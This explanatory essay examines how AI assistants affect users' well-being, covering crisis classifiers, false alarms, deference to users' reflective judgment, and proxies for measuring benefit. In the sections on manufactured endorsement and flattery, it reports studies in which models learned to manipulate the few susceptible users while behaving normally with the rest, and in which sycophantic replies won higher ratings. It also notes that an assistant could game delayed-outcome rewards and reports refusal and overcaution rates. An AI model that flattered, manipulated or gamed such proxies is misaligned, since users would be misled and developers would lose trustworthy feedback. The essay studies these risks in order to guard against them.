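OpenAI's 2025 figures compare the versions of GPT-5 released that August and October, and Anthropic's compare Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. The companies used different tests and graders, so these numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies. Most of the conversations were deliberately difficult, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

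The last row comes from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The row counts responses, not conversations. If 1% of responses failed independently, about 18% of conversations with 20 responses would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figure should be lower.

Even experts disagree about what a good response is. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were desirable, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians' agreement was only about 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect. Clinicians may agree more about whether a person is in trouble than about what to say to that person.

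In outside tests, too, models do better when the danger is obvious. In August 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with fiction and roleplay about suicide. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the safety company mpathic found that chatbots handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but missed subtler clues about eating disorders. In a study covered by HealthDay, researchers asked three chatbots 30 suicide-related questions, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions clinicians rated very high risk, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate risk levels.

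Preventing harm also depends on parts of the system other than the AI's replies, such as alerts to parents. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported on more than a dozen test accounts on ChatGPT for Teens. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after families link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. With so few accounts, the test gives little idea of how often the alerts fail, but it is good evidence that they can fail.

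### False alarms

When a problem is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk of suicide, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people at risk and about 999 who aren't, so about 12% of its flags would be correct. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases.

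Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens next. If an intervention brings a benefit b to someone at risk and costs c to someone who isn't, it does more good than harm on average when the chance that a flag is correct is above

c / (b + c)

If a helpline banner brings 100 points of benefit to someone at risk and 1 point of annoyance to anyone else, it is worth showing whenever the chance that the person is at risk is above about 1%. A message to someone's sister is far more intrusive. If a correct message also brings 100 points of benefit but a mistaken one does 50 points of harm, the chance has to be above 33%. Human review can help meet that threshold. Reviewers who confirm 90% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones would raise the share of correct flags from 12% to about 55%. This makes it reasonable for OpenAI to show a helpline number automatically but have people check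 before it contacts anyone.

The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate, because the people affected are not in danger and rarely complain. A novelist may get a banner every time she works on a chapter about suicide, since Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fictional scenarios. A man who says, a month after his wife's funeral, that he can't go on without her may want to talk about her but get a phone number instead. If he decides that the assistant is no use for serious conversations, he may not turn to it later, when he is at risk.

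Developers do measure one of these drawbacks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these topics, or about 1 in 1,300. But refusal rates don't show whether the answers are patronizing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its newest model is also less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. Common Sense Media found that Claude couldn't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere.

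Some false alarms would remain even if a classifier never misread a message. It could correctly detect that a user is fasting, grieving, or talking to a chatbot more than to his friends, and this might not be bad for him. Emotional dependence is the most doubtful of the harms developers look for. OpenAI's definition covers exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. A hedonist might see no harm in it for a lonely man whose companion chatbot makes him feel understood.

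### Safe but not much use

The main measure in OpenAI's October 2025 tests, "not_unsafe," passes any reply that contains nothing the company's policies disallow. Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether she should get out more. A reply telling her that only she can decide and that every choice is valid would pass, and so would one that asked what she misses and found her a choir near a bus route that runs late.

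In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues argue that this gap is built into safety work. They picture an AI system's possible behavior as a landscape. Failures such as manipulation are basins a system can slide into, and rules are hills that push it away. In the wide region past the hills, the system is merely "not-unsafe," and nothing moves it towards behavior that benefits anyone. They want developers to add basins on the far side, so that training draws the system towards helping people flourish.

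They compare the field to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century on illness before researchers began to study strengths and purpose. They also think that a positive aim might prevent harms more effectively than a list of prohibitions, which developers have to extend each time something new goes wrong. For example, an assistant that aimed at users' understanding would have less reason to flatter them. They support this by analogy with studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, so it remains a hypothesis about AI.

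They say that avoiding harm is justifiable whatever one's values, which is in tension with their claim that it depends on hidden value judgments. For example, a model may refuse to help build a bomb but help optimize a factory farm, because someone decided that only the bomb counted as harmful. The hard cases support the second claim, at least for harms that people accept for the sake of something else.

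Developers have begun to test how models handle some less acute cases. More than half of the 1,215 synthetic conversations in OpenAI's MentalHealthBench involve no acute problem, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Licensed psychologists and psychiatrists wrote the scoring criteria, which include practical guidance and respect for autonomy. Models still had difficulty asking for the right context and judging urgency. OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the scores, so the results need independent confirmation.

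Defenders of a harm-first approach can reply that users ought to be free within the wide safe region. An assistant that promoted friendship would have urged Ira to keep up friendships that did him no good, while one that only watched for crises would have left him alone. A company that promotes contested goods to a billion people could also make their lives more alike, even if it meant well. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system meant to support flourishing can become paternalistic if it contains hidden beliefs about the good life and steers users towards a narrow set of values. They propose to avoid this through consent, with users choosing a system that holds them to their own long-term goals.

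Consent is a good answer for people who ask for such a system, but it leaves open how an assistant should treat everyone else. Harm prevention has the same difficulty. Trusted Contact isn't paternalistic because it is optional, but it can't help a man in crisis who never turned it on. An optional mode for flourishing would also miss Marta, who is content and has no reason to look for it.

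## Deferring to what the person would endorse on reflection

Marta would never switch on an optional mode for flourishing, but she could tell an assistant what she thinks makes her life go well. The assistant could help her with that and set aside whatever theory its developers favor. Under this rule of deference, an adviser treats one option as better for a person than another when she would endorse it over the other. The adviser doesn't have to agree with desire theorists that her endorsement makes the option good for her. He might be a hedonist, or have no view, and follow her judgment because it is the best evidence he has or because the life is hers.

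### What there is to defer to

Suppose a man asks an assistant to find him another poker site. If the assistant defers to his current choices, it finds one. If it defers to his informed preferences, it first shows him how much he has lost this year and asks whether he still wants to play. If it defers to his settled values about his own life, it might remind him that he has talked for years about retiring at sixty.

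Machine-learning researchers usually start from choices. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they expect to get from it:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β is how reliably the person picks what he prefers. If β is 1 and the man chooses poker over sleep on 73% of nights, the model implies that poker has one more unit of expected utility for him than sleep. The model would imply this whether he plays because he loves poker or because he can't stop.

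The data even fit a man who consistently chooses what he likes least, because reversing the signs of β and of every utility leaves their products unchanged. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favoring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such possibilities. Anyone who infers preferences from choices therefore needs a separate view about when people choose well.

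### Choices as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has tried to supply one. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that the best reason to satisfy people's preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. When they aren't, he sees little reason to satisfy them. His account gives three conditions for treating a choice as evidence:

1. The person has true beliefs about her options.
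2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. She is choosing for her own good.

Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* illustrates these conditions with a woman who has a drink laced with arsenic. Her choice is no evidence that death is good for her if she doesn't know about the arsenic, if she is too distraught to judge, or if she drinks it because nothing else will convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water source of millions of people. The poker player may fail the third condition in a more ordinary way, by playing another game even though he knows it is bad for him.

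Checking the second and third conditions takes some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes that people accept whatever their theory of well-being, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. But if a platitude already gives the answer, nobody needs evidence from choices. Hersch suggests a more charitable reading, on which policy-makers use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation where people choose well, then trust choices in similar situations. An assistant might learn that its users choose well between things they have tried and badly when they are lonely late at night.

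Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, defends a cautious use of preferences against the economist Robert Sugden, who would judge policies by the opportunities they provide rather than by welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman's approach needs more work to show that preferences are reliable evidence of welfare.

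Hersch instead objects that platitudes support other measures just as well. Most people would also agree that a person can usually tell how well her life is going, so her life satisfaction is evidence too. When it conflicts with her choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to trust one over the other.

A study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman shows how large such conflicts can be. Patients' later judgments of the procedure had almost no correlation with its length (0.03), but correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Suppose one procedure lasts ten minutes with pain at 6 out of 10 throughout, and another is the same but continues for ten more minutes with pain at 2. The longer one causes more total pain (80 pain-minutes against 60), but patients will tend to remember it as less bad because its average of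 worst and final pain is 4 instead of 6. A hedonist who adds up moments would recommend the shorter procedure, while an adviser who defers to patients' memories would recommend the longer one.

### Respect for a person's own values

The second reason to defer doesn't depend on people being good judges. Haybron and Tiberius (2012), in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, argue that respect for persons forbids governments to assume any theory of well-being. Under their view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, governments should promote what the people affected see as good for them, which is pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle. This view guides policy without claiming that well-being is subjective, so someone who thinks that well-being is objective and that Marta is wrong about it can still agree that officials shouldn't act on his opinion.

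Pragmatic subjectivism defers to a person's "personal welfare values," the values she sees as bearing on her own well-being. Passing preferences don't count, so the poker player's wish for another game carries less weight than his hope of retiring at sixty. If Marta values contentment, an assistant following this rule wouldn't suggest changing her evenings. If she were an Aristotelian who thought she was wasting her abilities, it would tell her about the choir and perhaps the degree, though her daily life could be the same in both cases.

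In some ways the rule suits an assistant better than a government. Haybron and Tiberius conclude that there is no canonical way to find out what people value and that some indeterminacy will remain. A government has to look for values that millions of people share, while an assistant can ask one user and ask again when the answer is unclear. But the argument from respect is weaker for an assistant, because a user can ignore advice more easily than a law. A friend can tell Marta that she is selling herself short without being disrespectful, and an assistant could likewise say once that it disagrees and then help her in the way she wants.

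### Can an account of well-being be free of theory?

Hersch argues that no account for guiding policy can be about well-being as a whole, give useful guidance, and avoid relying on any theory of what well-being is, though this approach seems to offer all three. Wren-Lewis's case for treating psychological well-being as a primary good is not about well-being as a whole, and Hausman's account does not give useful guidance when measures conflict.

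Hersch argues that Haybron and Tiberius's account is either unnecessary or unsupported. If the main theories of well-being agree about what matters, any one of them would give the right verdict, and consulting people's values adds nothing. If the theories disagree, policy-makers need some reason to think that people's values are a good guide to their well-being. To tell when those values are mistaken, policy-makers need a standard, and the obvious one is a theory of well-being.

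It is also hard to tell which values count. A mother may say that nothing matters more to her than her children's success. That could be a view about her own well-being or only about theirs, and she may never have distinguished the two. Haybron and Tiberius leave this as a practical question, but Hersch thinks answering it requires a view about what well-being is.

His argument is a serious problem for the claim that deference makes people better off, but less of a problem for the argument from respect. A lawyer follows a client's decision to settle because the decision belongs to the client, without assuming that clients usually decide wisely. A developer could adopt deference for the same reason, but it would then give up the first of the three requirements, and it shouldn't advertise that its assistant improves people's well-being.

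### Endorsed veridical experiences

Hersch would rather give up the third requirement and rely on all the theories at once, as thinly as possible. He borrows an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who distinguished the hard core of a research program from the auxiliary claims that scientists revise to protect it. Hersch takes one core commitment from each family of theories:

- **Experience:** only a person's experiences contribute to her well-being. This comes from hedonism and other theories about mental states.
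- **Endorsement:** only things she endorses contribute to it. This comes from desire theories.
- **Existence:** only things that actually happen contribute to it. This comes from objective-list theories.

Together they imply that well-being consists of endorsed veridical experiences, meaning experiences that are of real things and that the person approves of. Hersch compares this to choosing a sport for three friends to watch. One likes basketball because it has a ball, one likes tennis because it has no physical contact, and one likes relay races because they have teams, so he offers them volleyball. He claims only that the account is a reasonable basis for policy, not that it is true.

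We can see which theories the compromise favors by applying it to some hard cases. The table shows whether each view would count the thing described as a benefit to the person, assuming that the objective list contains only friendship, knowledge and achievement.

| Case | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Hersch's compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta treasures a friend who is secretly bored by her | Yes | No | No | No |
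| A researcher's work leads to the cure she hoped for, but she never hears of it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A student learns history that she finds dull and useless | No | No | Yes | No |
| A man happily counts blades of grass, as he most wants to | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A penitent wears a painful shirt and approves of the pain | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In these cases the compromise matches desire theory four times, hedonism three times and the objective list once. Other cases would produce different totals, but the compromise is close to desire theory because desire theory already requires that what a person wants really happens, so the existence requirement adds nothing. The compromise is roughly a desire theory that ignores whatever the person never notices. Hersch acknowledges that it differs little from L. W. Sumner's view, on which something benefits a person if she desires it, it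 occurs and she is aware of it.

The objective-list theorist gives up the most, since nothing in the compromise distinguishes friendship from counting blades of grass. Hersch considered stronger requirements, but he rejected "objectively good" because it would be circular and "excellence" because it would leave out Sen's capabilities and simple lists of goods. Hedonists keep the idea that only experience matters but lose the idea that it has to be pleasant. An experience can meet all three requirements and still be bad for someone according to one of the theories the requirements came from.

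Using the compromise would also require a measure, and Hersch thinks there is currently no best one. He guesses that the most promising would be an index with one component for each of the three requirements. Its designer would have to decide how much weight to give each component, much as Daniel's sisters had to weigh enjoyment against achievement.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system shouldn't aim at a person's preferences at all. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these change over time and conflict between contexts, so it isn't clear which preferences a system would aim at. They propose that each system follow normative standards that fit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

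People already expect professionals to act on what a person would endorse on reflection. A good doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold just because the patient wants them, and a good piano teacher corrects a student's fingering even when the student would prefer praise. In a narrow role, this works well without a theory of well-being. A tutor's job is to teach algebra, and the student can decide how it fits into the rest of her life.

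The role of a general-purpose assistant is much less definite. When Marta asks whether she should get out more, a good assistant could reassure her, question her or find her a choir. The people who negotiate the standard will have to choose, and they will probably draw on their own theories of well-being. They may also decide that a good assistant defers to the user's considered judgment, which leads back to deference. The proposal does make those decisions public and open to challenge. Its fairness depends on who takes part, because a standard that companies negotiated largely among themselves could serve their interests better than Marta's.

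### Wishes that fit poor circumstances

People often learn to want what they can get. Hersch cites Sen's examples of a beggar, a landless laborer and a subjugated housewife who might all judge that their lives are going well. On Hausman's account their judgments would be poor evidence, since platitudes about poverty and subjugation suggest that they aren't judging competently. The argument from respect has a less comfortable result, because if the housewife sincerely values obedience as part of a good life for her, pragmatic subjectivism seems to imply that an adviser should help her obey.

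Treating every adapted wish as a mistake would also be wrong. Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives highly, and they know much more about those lives than the observers who doubt them. A better approach is to find out whether the person still has the wish after learning about alternatives. An assistant could tell the housewife about women from similar families who took jobs, including those who regretted it, and then help with whatever she decides. This only works if she can consider the alternatives safely, and she may not be able to if her husband reads her messages.

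Adaptation also works in the other direction. Institutions may shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives, and *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) discusses the problem this poses for policy. If an assistant shows a contented clerk that he could have been an engineer, he may end up with a better job and lower satisfaction. Economists call preferences endogenous when the thing being evaluated changes them. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) examines how this complicates judging large interventions such as environmental policies, and an assistant with a billion users is also a large intervention.

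### Earlier and later selves

Even someone with good options may judge them differently at different times. Suppose a nurse in a city is thinking of moving to a small island. She now rates the city 6 and the island 4. If she moves, in five years she will rate the island 8 and the city 3. If she stays, she will rate the city 7 and the island 3. An adviser who defers to her present judgment should tell her to stay. Deferring to her later judgment doesn't settle the question, because she will prefer whichever place she chose.

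He could compare the two later ratings and recommend the island, since 8 is more than 7. This assumes that both later selves use the scale in the same way, which is about as hard to justify as a comparison between two theories of well-being. Under this rule, he would also recommend a pill that made her delighted with everything. Most people would want to know how she came to be satisfied before giving her satisfaction any weight.

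The present self has a better claim to decide, because she is the one who has to act. But she should know what her later selves would say. An assistant could put her in touch with nurses who moved and nurses who stayed, and tell her that both groups will probably be pleased with their choice.

### How much reflection, and on what

Reflective endorsement avoids some of these problems, but someone has to specify how much information the person gets, in what order, and how long she thinks about it. In a cafeteria, people may take fruit or cake depending on which comes first in the line. Someone choosing there may already know all about both and be in no hurry, so giving her more information and time wouldn't show which she truly prefers.

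Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, report that economists have no consensus on how to infer welfare when people's choices are inconsistent, and want theorists to state which values they rely on. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, goes further and calls the attempt to purify preferences futile. She points out that economists model people as having precise attitudes, although people's attitudes are often fuzzy. If Daniel has no exact view about how achievement compares with enjoyment, then any exact view produced by a model of his ideal reflection is made up.

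Idealizing a person's preferences more also takes the result further from the actual person. *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* quotes Sumner's requirement that a theory of welfare "make your well-being depend on your own concerns." A version of Marta who had tried every kind of life and read all of philosophy might recommend opera and long-distance sailing, and Marta could reasonably question whether that advice reflects her own concerns.

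A more modest rule uses reflection that people can actually do. The assistant could give the person the main facts, wait a few days, ask again, and take the second answer. For a large decision, it could ask several times and in different ways. If the answers agree, the details of the specification probably don't matter much. If they keep changing, the assistant should conclude that the person has no settled view yet and shouldn't claim to be following one.

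### When the assistant shapes the judgment

An assistant that defers to a user's judgment has often talked to her while she was forming it, and may have influenced it. That isn't always a problem, since good advice also changes people's minds. But the assistant manufactures her endorsement if it wins her over in ways that don't help her see her options more clearly, such as flattery, repetition or leaving out an awkward fact.

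There is good evidence that assistants can shift judgments in this way. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions moved towards that side. Opinions about social media are probably easier to move than people's views of their own lives, and the survey came soon after the writing.

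More recently, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,604 people read or received AI advice about conflicts with other people. In one experiment, the conflicts were real ones from the participants' own lives. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, so an assistant that deferred to their approval would have learned to flatter them.

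Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects outside the laboratory by having a language model classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly 1 in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, for example by calling a partner's behavior toxic on little evidence. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than other conversations, but ratings were below average where there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgments. This suggests that some people come to regret such advice, which is a reason to prefer delayed ratings to immediate ones. But the classifier's only input was the conversations, so it could easily misclassify a fair description of a bad partner as a distorted one.

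Training can unintentionally make the problem worse. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them. The models behaved normally with the other users, so average ratings would not reveal the manipulation.

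A developer could test for manufactured endorsement by reversing the advice for some people. The assistant recommends option A to a random half of the volunteers and option B to the other half, and a few weeks later researchers ask everyone which option they endorse. Suppose 85% of the first half and 35% of the second half endorse A. If nobody reacts against advice, then 35% of people would endorse A whatever the assistant said, 15% would endorse B whatever it said, and 50% would endorse whichever option it recommended. A developer who had only the first result would see 85% approval, but about 59% of those approvers would have approved of the opposite advice.

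The researchers would need larger groups to detect smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points from around 50%, they would need about 1,600 people in each half. They would also have to limit the test to choices where either option is reasonable, because it would be wrong to give people bad advice about their marriages to see whether they took it.

A large effect doesn't prove manipulation. Both options may be good ones that grow on people, as the city and the island would grow on the nurse. Several further checks could help to tell the difference:

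- **Comparison:** a third group gets a plain list of facts, and a fourth talks to a knowledgeable person. If the assistant moves people much further than either, the facts alone probably don't explain it.
- **Disclosure:** the researchers show people what the assistant emphasized and left out, and ask again. A person whom true and relevant facts persuaded has little reason to change her mind.
- **Reasons:** people explain their choice and make the best case for the other option. Someone who can only repeat the assistant's phrases has probably not reflected much.
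- **Withdrawal:** people go without the assistant for a month before they answer.

None of these checks is decisive. People defend choices they have already made, so they can still endorse a choice after disclosure for bad reasons, and someone who explains their reasons poorly may have thought hard. But on topics where reversing the advice changes many answers and the other checks also give poor results, a developer should stop counting users' approval as evidence that the advice was good. The assistant could also ask for the user's view first and set out the case for each option before recommending one.

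The tests are harder to apply to influence that builds up over years. A control group that doesn't use the assistant will still have friends, colleagues and perhaps a therapist who do. If an assistant had slowly made a whole society more inclined to value, say, self-expression over loyalty, both groups would have changed, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the shift.

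## Measuring one user's well-being

Even after ruling out manufactured approval, a developer may not know whether an assistant made anyone's life better. To find out, the developer needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for well-being. The table compares six possible proxies.

| Proxy | Closest theory | When it arrives | How an assistant could raise it without helping | Cost in privacy |
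|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant ratings | Momentary desire, or hedonism if the question is about mood | Seconds | Flatter the user | Low |
| Later ratings and regret | Informed desire | Weeks to months | Persuade her to defend her choice | Moderate: someone must store the advice and contact her |
| Progress on her own goals | Desire theory | Weeks to years | Steer her towards easy goals | Moderate: goals reveal her plans |
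| Short validated questionnaires | Depends on the questions | Weeks | Send them after a cheerful chat | High if they cover mental health |
| Behavior outside the conversation | Objective list | Days to months | Push her to do whatever the developer counts | Highest |
| A model's inference from her messages | Usually hedonism | Seconds | Keep her on cheerful topics | High: it covers things she chose not to say |

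### What each proxy captures

Instant ratings capture a user's reaction to a reply before she has acted on it. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot were happier just afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. A hedonist should welcome that gain, but a few pleasant minutes are only a small part of a user's week.

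Later ratings capture what a user thinks once she has lived with the advice. Their main weakness is that people choose whether to answer. If half of all users regret a piece of advice, and 30% of them reply to the survey compared with 90% of the satisfied users, only 25% of the replies will express regret.

Measuring progress on a user's own goals comes closest to a desire theory of well-being. It works for Daniel if he wants to finish his apprenticeship, but not for Marta, who has no goals to report. Giving up a bad goal also counts as a failure on this measure, although it may be the best thing the assistant helped the user do.

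Short questionnaires can cover several theories of well-being at once. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the companion service Character.AI, averaged the answers to six questions from a longer inventory, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. An average like this can fail to show that a user's sense of belonging has weakened if their mood has improved.

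The six answers were consistent enough to give a reliability of about 0.88, so roughly 12% of the variation in scores was noise. That is good for a short questionnaire, but the noise affects both the first score and the second, so one user's score would have to change by about 0.94 standard deviations before a developer could be 95% confident that the change was real. The effects of AI systems in randomized trials are usually closer to 0.1 standard deviations. Questionnaires can therefore show how a large group is doing, but they can rarely show that an assistant helped a particular person.

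Behavior outside the conversation includes sleep, spending, phone calls and whether Marta went to the choir. It is harder to fake than an opinion, but its meaning depends on the person, since a happy hermit and a lonely man might have the same call log. Collecting it also exposes information about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

A model can guess a user's mood from her messages without asking her anything. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, point out that people often hide their feelings, deliberately or not, which makes emotion recognition from a single source less accurate. Researchers have turned to signals that are harder to control, such as heart rate, skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions. Measuring these signals is more intrusive because people can't choose to keep them private.

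### Advice that people follow

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

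The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as depression, anxiety and mood, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was only −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People advised by a model that knew personal details about them scored slightly higher (by 0.05) than those advised by a model that didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

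On a five-point scale of how much better the advice had made them feel, people who followed it gave ratings about one point higher than people who didn't. The gap was just as large between people who followed suggestions about their hobbies and people who didn't. Perhaps following almost any suggestion feels good, or perhaps people who were ready to change something also tended to feel better. Without the hobby group, a developer who looked only at later ratings might have credited the advice for the difference.

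Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation were better than none. Each participant also had only one conversation, and people who use an assistant every day may respond differently.

### Flattery and its effects over weeks

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) expands the sycophancy experiments described earlier to three, with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed their own conflicts for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Those it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the replies 9% better and themselves 13% more likely to return to the model. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those with the sycophantic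 model apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to make up with someone, which is partly a moral matter. An apology might do more for the friend than for the user. An objective-list theorist would count a damaged friendship as a loss to the user too, while a hedonist would want to know whether the user ended up lonelier or was just glad to be told she was right. The study also used a disapproving model as the comparison, so the disapproval may explain some of the difference.

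*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans that compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. Participants who used an AI system discussed a personal topic with it every other day. Those with the sycophantic model felt better and more understood after their sessions than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it went in the opposite direction to the session ratings, which are what a developer normally sees.

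Ratings can also become less favorable with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session and 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions.

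After four weeks, relationship-seeking had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers use in training, overestimate how much people will later approve of a relationship-seeking model.

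### Effects that no conversation reveals

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce it. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met others in person more often. Neither their emotional state nor the time they spent working changed detectably.

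Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. People who had abstained for two weeks also felt more competent and more autonomous than the others. These gains had not appeared at the end of the abstinence period, so a developer who measured only then would have missed them.

The theories would judge the result differently. Better relationships and more autonomy count as benefits on most objective lists, and a desire theorist would agree if people wanted them. A hedonist would count reduced loneliness as a benefit to the extent that it made people feel better, but the mood measure showed no sign of that.

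The evidence is weaker at the follow-up because many people dropped out. About 76% of those who had abstained for two weeks answered the last survey, compared with 66% of the others, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants also knew which group they were in. But the finding illustrates a problem with any proxy that comes from the conversation. If a man asks an assistant about a spreadsheet instead of a colleague, he may get a perfect answer and rate it highly, and nothing in the exchange will show that he missed a chat at work.

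Software designed to improve well-being may do better than a general assistant. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several universities, loneliness fell and sense of belonging grew slightly faster among students who used an app called Flourish than among those who didn't, with standardized effects of only 0.03 and 0.04. Still, these effects suggest that the disappointing results for chatbots come partly from what developers designed them to do.

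### Why delayed outcomes are hard to train on

A developer might respond to these trials by training on how users are doing a few weeks after a conversation instead of on their instant ratings. Data on those outcomes are sparse, because most users won't answer a survey. They are also noisy, because jobs, illnesses and families affect people's lives more than an assistant does. And it is hard to tell how much any one reply contributed to an outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem.

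Suppose an improved assistant raises users' well-being by 0.1 standard deviations over two weeks, in which each user gets 100 replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. Detecting the combined effect of all 100 replies would therefore take about 1,600 people per group. If every reply contributed equally, each would have an effect of 0.001 standard deviations, which would take about 16 million people per group to detect. If one user in ten answered the survey, the developer would have to send it to about 320 million people to fill both groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in instant ratings between two replies would take about 400 people per group.

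Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that take longer-term effects into account. The easiest to obtain is a score for features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective or keeps comfort separate from endorsement. Someone still has to check whether these features improve lives. The hardest to obtain comes from comparing whole conversations and preferring those that users regret less, which requires waiting for the outcomes.

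A value model predicts from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out. Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance before the first reply that a user won't regret her decision, then 55% after the first reply and 40% after the second. She makes the decision after the third reply and doesn't regret it, which counts as 1. Each reply is scored by the change in the estimate, so the three replies score +0.05, −0.15 and +0.60. The total is 0.50, the final outcome minus the starting estimate. No reply can change the starting estimate, so an assistant gains nothing overall by inflating the estimate in the middle of the conversation.

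This protection works only if the developer eventually measures a real outcome. For the many users who never answer the survey, the developer would have only the model's last estimate, and an assistant could then get more reward by making its conversations merely resemble ones that turn out well. Anderson and colleagues also note that the method doesn't help with specification. Someone still has to decide whether to predict regret, mood or progress towards goals, and so which theory of well-being to follow.

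### How training weakens a proxy

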